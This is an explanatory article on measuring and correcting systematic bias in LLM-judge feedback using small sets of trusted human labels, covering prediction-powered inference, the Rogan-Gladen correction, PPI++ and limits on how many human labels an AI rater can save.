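# Correcting systematic bias in AI-generated feedback with a small set of trusted human labels

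## What are AI feedback, systematic error and trusted labels?

AI feedback consists of scores or preferences that a model, instead of a person, assigns to a language model's outputs. Developers use it to report how good a system is and to train systems to produce more of what scored well. A model is faster and cheaper than paid human readers, but it makes mistakes, and these are often systematic, meaning they tend to go in the same direction. Trusted labels are a small set of human labels that developers treat as correct; some papers call them clean or gold labels. Developers can use them to measure the systematic error and perhaps remove it. Whether a few hundred trusted labels can correct many thousands of AI labels depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes and how the AI labels will be used.

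### From an answer to a label

An AI rater is a model that gives AI feedback. Much of the literature calls it an LLM judge, a name that goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describes three set-ups. In pairwise comparison, the rater is given a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a correct solution to the prompt, which helps with mathematics. GPT-4, then the strongest rater, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

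*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes how to get preferences and scores from a language model. The prompt contains instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and ends with a request for the number of the preferred response. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to one. The result might be 0.6 and 0.4, which they can keep or round to 1 and 0. For a score from 1 to 10, they read off ten probabilities and average the scores, weighting each by its probability. The reported number is the average of these results over many prompts, either a mean score or the share of comparisons that one system wins against another.

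Training takes more steps. A preference label is a record of which of two responses to a prompt the rater, human or AI, judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the recipe, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and train a reward model on them, that is, a model that predicts how good a response is. Lastly they adjust the language model so that its responses earn a high predicted reward. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, training the reward model minimises the average of

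−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training therefore sets the gap in reward to match how often one sort of response beats another in the labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. It applies a loss of the same shape to the language model itself, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with the model's starting version as the baseline. In both methods a lean in the labels passes into the trained model.

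Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, replaces the human raters with an AI rater. Lee and colleagues credit the first attempt to Bai and colleagues, whose *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the AI preferences came from a separate language model that followed a written set of principles, the "constitution". *Constitutional AI* did not directly compare human and AI labels, but Lee and colleagues did in a paper that first appeared in 2023. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-feedback model. In helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The AI-feedback model did better on harmlessness,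 with 88% of its responses harmless against 76% for the human-feedback model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

These results explain much of the appeal of AI feedback, but they don't show whether it is biased. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and when the researchers adjusted for length, the models' win rates fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. The best AI labels matched human preferences on 78% of summary pairs. Human annotators agreed with one another on only 73–77%, so treating human labels as "trusted" is a working assumption. Lee and colleagues warned that a rater's biases can pass into its preference labels, and that reinforcement learning may then amplify them.

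### Random and systematic error

Random errors are unrelated to an item's content, while systematic errors tend in the same direction for a given kind of item. Two raters can be equally accurate even if one makes only random errors and the other only systematic ones.

If two systems, A and B, are equally good, careful readers would pick each one 5,000 times in 10,000 comparisons. An AI rater that flips 10% of the labels at random takes 500 wins from each system and gives them to the other, so both still have 5,000. Another rater favours longer answers, and A always writes the longer one. This rater wrongly picks A in one-fifth of the comparisons that B should win. That also produces 1,000 wrong labels, but they all favour A, which ends up with 6,000 wins.

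| | 10% random flips | Longer answer favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 90% | 90% |
| Reported win rate of A (true value 50%) | 50% | 60% |
| 95% interval, 10,000 labels | 49–51% | 59–61% |
| 95% interval, 1,000,000 labels | 49.9–50.1% | 59.9–60.1% |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels makes both intervals ten times narrower, but for the second rater this only increases confidence in a wrong number.

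Even random error shifts the measured win rate when one system is better than the other. If A truly wins 60% of comparisons, randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowers its expected win rate to 58%, because more A wins than B wins are flipped. Collecting more labels will still show which system is better, but recovering the true margin requires an estimate of the flip rate. A bias towards longer responses, by contrast, can reverse the ranking.

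The same holds in training. Suppose length is the only visible difference between the two systems' answers. A reward model trained on the randomly flipped labels learns no difference in reward, while one trained on the other set learns that longer answers win 60% of the time. In the formula above, that means a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for length alone. A language model that maximises this reward will write longer answers.

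Asking the same rater again has similar limits. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models each judge 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on that pair. Eleven repeats were enough to recover the 50-trial majority with 95% probability, but that majority can still reflect bias. One model's majority favored the answer shown first in 21 of the 29 pairs. The study is small, and both raters come from one company. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 raters and also found that a consistent rater can be biased. Qwen 3 8B had near-perfect test–retest reliability (0.992) but the strongest position bias of the panel, with the share of wins going to one position differing from one half by 0.192.

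### What an error depends on

Researchers who study noisy labels classify errors by what makes them more likely. The random flips above are the simplest case, because every label has the same probability of flipping. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls this symmetric noise.

Errors may also depend on the true label. A rater that checks facts might pass 20% of false answers while failing only 5% of true ones. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes such errors with a table of the probability that each true label turns into each observed one. For an AI rater, this table is the confusion matrix. It has few entries to estimate (two for two labels, six for three), so a small trusted set is well suited to the task. Real raters make errors of this type. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli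 asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Where all nine were wrong, 51% of the confusions came from answering "contradiction" too often, although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of the items.

A third possibility is that errors depend on a feature of the item, such as an answer's length or its place in the prompt. A confusion matrix can miss this dependence entirely. In the example, if the answers are in random order, the rater that favours length errs in 10% of cases where the first answer is better and in 10% of cases where the second is. Its matrix is therefore identical to that of the rater with random flips, and distinguishing the two requires checking how their errors vary with answer length.

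Position bias is easier to correct than length bias, because the order of two answers has no bearing on which is better. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the verdict was the same in both. Lee and colleagues averaged the results from the two orders. Neither method needs human labels. Correcting for length requires some outside judgement of when the longer answer deserved to win, because an answer may be longer for good reason.

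Group-level bias is error that varies with groups of people, dialects or topics. Formally, a group is one more feature, but an average error rate can easily hide this bias. If a rater errs on 30% of the items from a group that makes up a twentieth of the data, and on 5% of everything else, its overall error rate is 6.25%. A random sample of 200 trusted labels will contain about ten from that group.

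All correction assumes that the AI label carries some information about the true label. For two labels, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that, for every item, the chance of mislabelling a true positive and the chance of mislabelling a true negative add up to less than one. If the sum is greater than one, the AI label is evidence for the opposite label.

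### How large the errors are

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang audited eight AI raters, made up of four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model. They tested for bias on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead a rater. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of those from the MiniMax releases. Verbosity bias, tested by adding a fixed string of harmless padding, fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. Across the eight raters, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts when the order was reversed (correlation −0.957). But the newest MiniMax release, M2.7, had the highest rate of the four at 14.7%, so later versions are not always more consistent.

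Some flips under reversal must be chance, since a rater that varies at random will sometimes change its verdict whatever the order. The audit kept this effect small by running the raters almost deterministically. A more serious limit is that the bias figures come from a single, adversarial dataset. Norman and colleagues report a verbosity result that looks quite different. For all 21 raters, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. However, they measured ordinary answers at their natural lengths, while Yang and colleagues added words that contributed nothing, so a rater could pass one test and fail the other. Norman and colleagues also caution that they used one rubric, and they do not claim that the bias has gone. Position bias varied widely among their frontier raters, from 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2.

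Taking several votes from one model may not cancel its errors, because the votes can share them. Yang and colleagues took one, three and five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model and obtained accuracies of 0.463, 0.475 and 0.482. This result is weak evidence on its own, because with a single-vote accuracy below one half, even fully independent votes would not have helped. The stronger evidence comes from all the juries that drew repeated votes from one model. On LLMBar, a formula that assumes independent errors was off by a median of 0.078 from the observed accuracy, compared with 0.008 for one that allows for correlated errors. The correlations were between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax.

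Juries made up of different models do better, though less so than their size suggests. If n raters have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.206, the ten raters that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined are worth about 3.5. Greater accuracy did not bring greater independence. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each 91–93% accurate, yet their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4. Kohli's nine raters from seven model families were worth 2.2, and since the formula levels off at 1/ρ, no number of similar raters would have taken the panel past about 2.6. The best single model matched or beat the panel on two of his three datasets by a clear margin, and trailed it by only 0.2 percentage points on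 the other. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, where independent voters of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting.

Agreement among AI raters therefore cannot show that they are right, which is why labels from another source are needed. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each rater's accuracy and find the mistakes that raters share.

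### What there is to correct

To correct a reported number, one can compare AI and human labels on the trusted items and subtract the average gap, a method called residual correction. This is not enough for training, because the average gap does not identify which labels are wrong. In the example of the length-favouring rater, subtracting ten percentage points fully corrects A's win rate but leaves all 1,000 wrong labels in the training data. One option for training is to correct the labels first, by estimating how the rater errs and then reweighting or replacing the suspect labels. Another is to train on the AI labels as they are and correct the model afterwards, for instance with a final stage of training on only the trusted labels.

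## How do a few human labels correct an average AI score?

A developer can estimate what share of a model's answers are acceptable by having an AI rater judge thousands of them, which gives a precise estimate that may be biased, or by having people judge a couple of hundred, which gives an unbiased estimate with a wide margin of error. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two sets of labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023 for means, quantiles and regression coefficients. For a mean, it amounts to residual correction with a margin of error.

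### Subtracting the average gap

For a pass/fail judgement, write Y for the human label of an answer (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and f for the AI label. For every answer, Y = f − (f − Y). This is trivially true, but averaging both sides splits the number the developer wants into two parts:

average human label = average AI label − average gap between the AI and human labels.

The average AI label needs no people, so developers can estimate it on a large sample of N answers. The average gap needs both kinds of label, so they estimate it on n trusted answers. The corrected score is

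(mean AI label on the N answers) − (mean gap on the n trusted answers).

This derivation holds however the rater errs. The rater may favour long answers, confident answers, or its own answers. The developers do not need to know which, because the gap on a random sample includes all of these errors in their usual proportions. The same formula works for scores from 1 to 10 and for win rates.

The correction depends on how people choose and label the trusted answers. The answers must be a random sample of those the score covers (some methods allow deliberately uneven sampling, but they require knowing each item's chance of selection). If staff label the answers that look suspicious, they will probably find a larger gap between the AI's scores and the human labels than exists elsewhere, and subtract too much. The human labels must also be correct. If people pass five answers in a hundred that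 they should have failed, the corrected score will be five points too high, and its margin of error won't reflect the mistake.

The correction also requires that nobody has tuned the rater on the trusted answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) counts even informal adjustments as tuning, such as reading through the disagreements and rewording the prompt. A tuned rater fits the trusted answers better than the rest, so the gap measured on them is too small.

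If the two samples are separate, their variances add up:

variance of the corrected score = Var(f)/N + Var(f − Y)/n.

With human labels alone, the variance of the estimated average would be Var(Y)/n. When N is large, PPI is therefore more precise if the gap between the AI score and the human label varies less from answer to answer than the human labels do. The average size of the gap doesn't matter. If an AI rater scored every answer exactly two points too high, the gap would never vary, and a single trusted label would be enough to remove the bias. A rater that is right on average but makes large errors on individual answers may not improve precision at all.

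### An example with 200 trusted labels

Suppose an AI rater passes 80% of 10,000 answers. The developers draw another 200 answers at random from the same source and have both the rater and people judge them.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater passes | 126 | 34 | 160 |
| AI rater fails | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

On these answers, the rater passes 80% and people pass 65%, so the mean gap is 15 percentage points. Subtracting that gap from the rater's 80% gives a corrected score of 65%.

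To find the standard error, note that the gap is +1 for the 17% of answers that only the rater passes, −1 for the 2% that only people pass, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.19 − 0.15², or 0.1675. The standard error is then

√(0.16/10,000 + 0.1675/200) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 points. From the 200 human labels alone it would be √(0.65 × 0.35/200), or 3.4 points.

| | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
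| AI labels, uncorrected | 80% | 79.2–80.8% |
| Human labels alone | 65% | 58.4–71.6% |
| PPI | 65% | 59.3–70.7% |

PPI removes a 15-point error from the uncorrected score. Here it gives the same estimate as averaging the human labels alone, with a margin of error about 13% smaller, which is a small improvement for 10,000 AI labels. Adding more AI labels would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Even a million AI labels would leave a standard error of 2.9 points.

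Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found the same limit when estimating the share of the top four results that were relevant on a benchmark of shopping searches. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet cut it to 3.50, but adding only 3,000 did nearly as well. Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a live search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgements. A test on real customers then confirmed the ranking. This is encouraging, though a random guess would rank three versions correctly one time in six.

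### Correcting through the confusion matrix

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the same labels differently. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI raters. The correction needs two numbers from the confusion matrix, sensitivity and specificity. In the example, sensitivity, the share of truly good answers that the rater passes, is 126/130, or 96.9%. Specificity, the share of truly bad answers that the rater fails, is 36/70, or 51.4%.

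The rater's passes consist of good answers that it rightly passes and bad answers that it wrongly passes. If θ is the true pass rate, then

AI pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (AI pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers from the example, this is (0.80 + 0.514 − 1) / (0.969 + 0.514 − 1), which is again 65%.

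The denominator, Youden's J, is the rate at which the rater passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. Here that is 96.9% minus 48.6%, or about 0.48. If J is 0, the formula divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a test equally likely to be positive for true cases and for everyone else gives no information about how many true cases there are. J is positive when the rater's two error rates add up to less than one, which is the condition from the previous section.

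This method can correct an average score even when errors depend on something a confusion matrix can't represent, such as an answer's length. The answers with trusted labels must come from the same source as the others, so that sensitivity and specificity are averages over the same mixture of long and short answers. If developers apply the two rates to a different set of answers, the correction can be wrong because the mixture may differ.

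### When the two methods disagree

PPI and Rogan-Gladen agree in the example only because the rater passes exactly 80% of both sets. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a form that makes the difference easy to see:

estimate = human pass rate on the trusted answers + w × (AI pass rate on the N answers − AI pass rate on the trusted answers).

Setting w to 0 ignores the AI labels, setting it to 1 gives PPI, and setting it to 1/J, which is 2.07 in the example, gives Rogan-Gladen. If the rater had passed 82% of the 10,000 answers instead of 80%, the PPI estimate would be 67% and the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be 69.1%.

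Which of these is better depends on where the extra two points come from. If the 10,000 answers really are better than the trusted ones, Rogan-Gladen is right. Replacing a bad answer with a good one raises the expected number of AI passes by only 0.48, because the rater would have passed nearly half of the bad answers anyway. A two-point rise in the AI pass rate therefore implies a 4.1-point rise in the share of good answers.

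But if both sets are random samples from the same source, the difference is luck, and what matters is how far luck also moved the human pass rate in the trusted sample. People passed 79% of the answers that the rater passed and 10% of those that it failed. A trusted sample with two points too few AI passes would therefore tend to have about 1.4 points too few human passes, so the best value of w is around 0.69. PPI's value of 1 is somewhat too high, while Rogan-Gladen's is three times too high and mostly adds noise. Its standard error in the example is 4.9 points, worse than the 3.4 from ignoring the AI rater. (*PPI++* (2023) chooses w from the data, so that with enough labels the result is never less precise than human labels alone.)

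The example illustrates a general result. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that when people label a random sample, PPI's large-sample variance is never greater than Rogan-Gladen's if the rater is better than chance. The variances are equal only if the rater makes no mistakes. In simulations with 2,000 items, the gap between the methods grew as the rater got worse. For a rater with 60% sensitivity and specificity, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the most efficient methods. With only about 20 trusted labels, Rogan-Gladen's estimates were also noticeably biased, because dividing by a badly estimated J distorts the result. PPI doesn't have this bias at any sample size.

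Chen and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two models. They took 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as raters. They treated a random tenth of the human votes as trusted labels and repeated the split 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of rater and rival, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. In another, they nearly always did because the rater's errors happened to cancel out. The PPI intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, covering most of the scale.

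The PPI intervals aren't impressive either. A tenth of the votes is 41 to 49 labels, and in a close contest the textbook formula gives an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide from those labels alone. So plain PPI probably lost precision here by using the AI labels. The raters were poor, with J estimated at between 0.14 and 0.46. Correcting a rater like this fixes the bias, but the developers would have done as well by averaging only the human votes.

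### Reusing trusted labels for a new model

The comparison by Chen and colleagues leaves out one advantage of Rogan-Gladen, which is that its correction may still work when the model under evaluation changes. PPI's gap depends on how many bad answers the rater can pass by mistake, so it changes with the model, while the rater's sensitivity and specificity may stay the same. Suppose 75% of a new model's answers deserve to pass, and the rater errs at the same rates as before. The rater will pass 84.8% of the new answers. Subtracting the old gap of 15 points gives 69.8%, which is too low, while Rogan-Gladen gives exactly 75% without any new human labels. This could save a lot of work for a team that tests a new model every few weeks.

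The correction can mislead if the rater errs at different rates on the new model. Suppose the new model is no better than the old one, at 65%, but its bad answers are more persuasive, so the rater catches 41% of them instead of 51%. The AI pass rate rises from 80% to 83.5%. Rogan-Gladen still uses the old error rates, so it turns that 3.5-point rise into 7.2 points and reports 72.2% instead of 65%. Because it divides the error in the pass rate by J, the final error is largest with the weakest raters.

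Fiedler shows how badly this can go with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the rater, the results were:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 in biology (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of trusted labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
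| Rogan-Gladen, separate trusted labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI with a tuned weight, separate trusted labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected labels favour the wrong model, and Rogan-Gladen with shared labels more than doubles the error, yet its interval still excludes zero. These errors occur because the rater could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In the trusted labels, J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI identifies the better model but overstates its lead, and its interval just misses the true value.

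Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing labels between them, which uses some of the labels that sharing would save. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the two models' true scores differed by only 0.3 points, and the difference in J between them was small enough to be due to chance. Rogan-Gladen with shared labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, while PPI estimated a gap of 0.9 points and its interval included zero.

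### Raters that approve almost everything

A rater with a J as low as 0.09 can still look accurate. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on the programs, and each then judged the feedback from all fourteen as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a rater could approve nearly everything and still be right most of the time.

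An AI rater that passes 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback has a J of 0.21, which is the sum of the two rates minus one. If one model's feedback is valid 92.5% of the time and another's 86.5%, this rater will pass 94.4% and 93.2%, so a real difference of six points shrinks to about one. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but recognised the smallest share of valid feedback, at 83.8%.

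Voting helped only partly, because more than a quarter of the invalid items got past all fourteen raters, and no voting rule could catch those. Taking the majority verdict gave a maximum error of 14.8 percentage points across the six models, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts. Rejecting an item whenever at least four raters objected reduced the maximum error to 2.8 points, but the researchers needed human labels to choose that threshold.

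Their most accurate method extends the Rogan-Gladen equation to all the raters at once. For each pair of a feedback-writing model and a rater, the equation predicts the share of the model's feedback that the rater will approve. A regression uses the 196 observed shares to estimate 42 unknowns, which are the fourteen models' rates of valid feedback and the fourteen raters' sensitivities and specificities. It penalizes estimates that disagree with the human labels, most heavily for specificity, where the raters are weakest. Without any human labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points, because lenient raters and excellent models produce similar approval rates. Human labels for one model reduced the maximum error to that of the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced it to 1.2 points.

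Jain and colleagues describe this as a small amount of annotation, but it is far more than the 200 labels in the earlier example. People labelled every piece of feedback from five of the six models, which meant between 4,700 and 5,100 labels and an estimated 200 hours of work. The "maximum" error of 1.2 is also an average. Calibrating on five models leaves only one for testing, so the figure is the error on that one model, averaged over the six ways of choosing it. The method also depends on a rater's sensitivity and specificity being the same for every model, which was not true for Fiedler's biology questions. This assumption seems to have held well enough for these six models, which all wrote the same kind of feedback on the same programs.

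### A correction for each system

When developers compare two systems, they can avoid this assumption by labelling a random sample from each and correcting each one separately. The corrected comparison can differ from the raw one. Arawjo demonstrates evalstats, an open-source Python package for analysing AI evaluations, with the example of a student building a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The student wants to know whether an instruction to write plainly improves the feedback. An AI rater scores the feedback out of 25 for 60 sessions, with and without the instruction. The feedback scores 0.08 points lower with the instruction, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98, which suggests that the instruction has no effect.

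The student then labels 15 items per condition by hand. After correction, plain writing is 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The rater had been rewarding length, and plain writing made the feedback shorter, so the bias hid the improvement. The student could not have detected this bias from the intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement, because it was high (0.83) between the rater and the student.

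This example uses synthetic data, and Arawjo built both the bias and the benefit into it. The true benefit was 1.5 points, but the simulated rater's bias toward length canceled nearly all of it. Across 60 random draws of the data, the corrected estimate averaged 1.46 points, compared with 0.24 from the raw scores. However, with fifteen labels per condition, the verdict changed in only about 63% of the draws, so a sample that small will often miss a bias this large.

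Arawjo's other example uses 860 real essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained human raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six AI raters did (p = 0.0002), mainly because the AI raters were too generous to essays on one topic. With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time, which is the expected rate for a test at the 5% level when there is no real difference. This is better evidence that the correction works outside a simulation, but only for avoiding a false finding. The human labels alone would have avoided it equally often, and because the topics barely differed, the example can't show whether the correction would have found a real difference.

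### What the correction leaves unchanged

The wrong labels stay in place, as with the length-favouring rater in the previous section. In the 200-label example, about 1,700 of the 8,000 passes and about 200 of the 2,000 fails are wrong, judging by the trusted sample. Subtracting 0.15 from every label would turn each pass into 0.85 and each fail into −0.15, so the order of the answers wouldn't change. Rogan-Gladen stretches the scale as well as shifting it, but it also keeps the order for any rater with a positive J. Correcting each system separately can change which system ranks higher, as it did for the plain-writing instruction, and correcting each group of people or topics separately can change which group ranks higher. Two answers from the same system and group still keep the same order.

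A preference label depends only on the order of two answers, so subtracting the same constant from both scores never changes it. If the AI rater gives a long, wrong answer 8 out of 10 and a short, correct one 6, subtracting the average gap between AI and human scores, say 1.5 points, leaves them at 6.5 and 4.5, and the long answer still scores higher.

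## How many human labels does an AI rater save, and which items should people label?

In the 200-label example, plain PPI narrowed the margin of error by only 13%, partly because it gives the AI labels full weight. PPI++ uses a better weight, but most of the uncertainty usually remains. When the rater is no better than the model it judges, its labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

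### Choosing the weight

Let w again be the weight on the AI labels, with w = 1 for plain PPI. With unlimited AI labels, the variance of the corrected score is

( Var(Y) − 2w Cov(Y, f) + w² Var(f) ) / n,

which is smallest when w = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f). With N AI labels, *PPI++* divides this weight by 1 + n/N. For pass/fail labels, the ratio is the human pass rate among answers the rater passed, minus the rate among those it failed. This is the 0.69 found earlier for the example, and the adjustment for 10,000 AI labels lowers it to 0.67.

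The same formula implies that plain PPI is less precise than human labels alone when Var(f) is more than twice Cov(Y, f) (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). For pass/fail labels, this means plain PPI helps only if the human pass rate is more than 50 points higher on items the AI passed than on items it failed. A simulation in *PPI++* is exactly at the boundary. Its AI score is the true score plus random noise with the same variance, so the gap between the AI and human scores varies as much as the human labels do, and plain PPI gains nothing. Giving the AI scores a weight of one half cuts the variance in half.

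With the best weight, the variance becomes

Var(Y)/n × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the AI and human labels. In the example the covariance is 0.11, so ρ² is 0.11²/(0.2275 × 0.16), or about 0.33. The variance falls by a third, and 200 human labels do the work of about 300. With 10,000 AI labels instead of an unlimited number, they do the work of 297, compared with 267 under plain PPI.

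| Correlation ρ | ρ² | 200 human labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 267 |
| 0.58 | 0.33 | 300 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 400 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 556 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 1,053 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 2,051 |

The number of human labels saved grows slowly with the correlation between AI and human scores until that correlation is very high. In Arawjo's simulations with evalstats, AI raters with a ρ² of 0.4 increased the effective number of human labels by a factor of about 1.57 on average and 1.36 in the worst case. At a ρ² of 0.2, the worst-case factor was 1.06, and Arawjo advises against using a rater below that level. Even at 0.4, the absolute saving can be small, since 30 human labels and 300 AI scores together are only as informative as 47 human labels.

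With very few human labels, PPI++ can do worse than using those labels alone, because it must also use them to estimate how much weight to give the AI ratings. To limit this problem, evalstats pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable value and reports no corrected results for fewer than 15 labels. Small samples can also make the rater look too accurate. If it agrees with people on all 30 trusted items, the measured gap between them never varies, so the method treats the rater as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items for each condition, one that the rater wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails.

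### Why high agreement can save nothing

The percentage of items on which the rater and people agree is a poor guide to ρ. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are good, and a rater passes 95% of them at random. It will agree with the human labels 90.5% of the time, and its average score will be exactly right, but its correlation with the human labels is zero. The developers can't tell that the average is right without estimating the gap, which takes as many labels as estimating the score directly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that such a rater exists for any level of agreement that is at least 50% and below 100%.

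The correction is also needed when agreement between the AI rater and people is high. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality and counted how often a test on the uncorrected AI scores found a difference. For scores from 1 to 5, false findings were most common when standard measures of agreement were between 0.8 and 0.9, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because systematic error is easier to detect when a rater has little random error, and it then appears as a difference between the systems. For pass/fail labels, higher agreement did reduce the risk. But with a Cohen's kappa (agreement adjusted for chance) of 0.81, about 37% of tests could still give a false finding, instead of the intended 5%. With the correction, the rate stayed near 5%.

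### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues ("LLM as judge won't beat twice the data") prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the AI rater's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are good. In that case, using the rater can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose that 900 of a new model's 1,000 answers are good, and that the rater judges 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The most useful rater with this accuracy catches all 100 bad answers and wrongly fails 100 good ones. Every answer it passes is then good, but an answer it fails is equally likely to be good or bad. The uncertainty about those 200 failed answers leaves 56% of the original variance, so each human label gives as much precision as 1.8 labels would without the rater. If the rater instead misses 50 bad answers and wrongly fails 50 good ones, the figure drops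 to about 1.25. A rater that passes everything is also right 900 times, but it saves no labels. As bad answers become rarer, the best case approaches two, provided the rater still makes as many mistakes as there are bad answers.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that, for pass/fail labels, no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight, if people label a uniform random sample and the method treats the rater as a black box. For PPI++, they extended the limit to raters that are better than the evaluated model. A rater that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. A tenfold saving therefore requires a rater that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model it judges.

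The hardest case is a new model that is more accurate than the rater and right whenever the rater is. If the task is to choose between two answers, then whenever the new model is wrong, the rater has chosen the same wrong answer. The rater therefore marks all of the model's mistakes as correct, and the limit falls from 2 to 1.125. Uncorrected scores from this rater would rank a set of such models in reverse order, because it marks every improvement on its own answers as an error.

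In experiments, the savings were often well below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, Dorner and colleagues marked one model's answers using another's as the answer key. The savings factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, where the theorem doesn't apply because the judged model is weaker. Using the rater's probability for each answer instead of a firm verdict always helped, but not enough to pass two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Raters and the models they judge have both improved a great deal since, but the theorem depends only on how the two compare.

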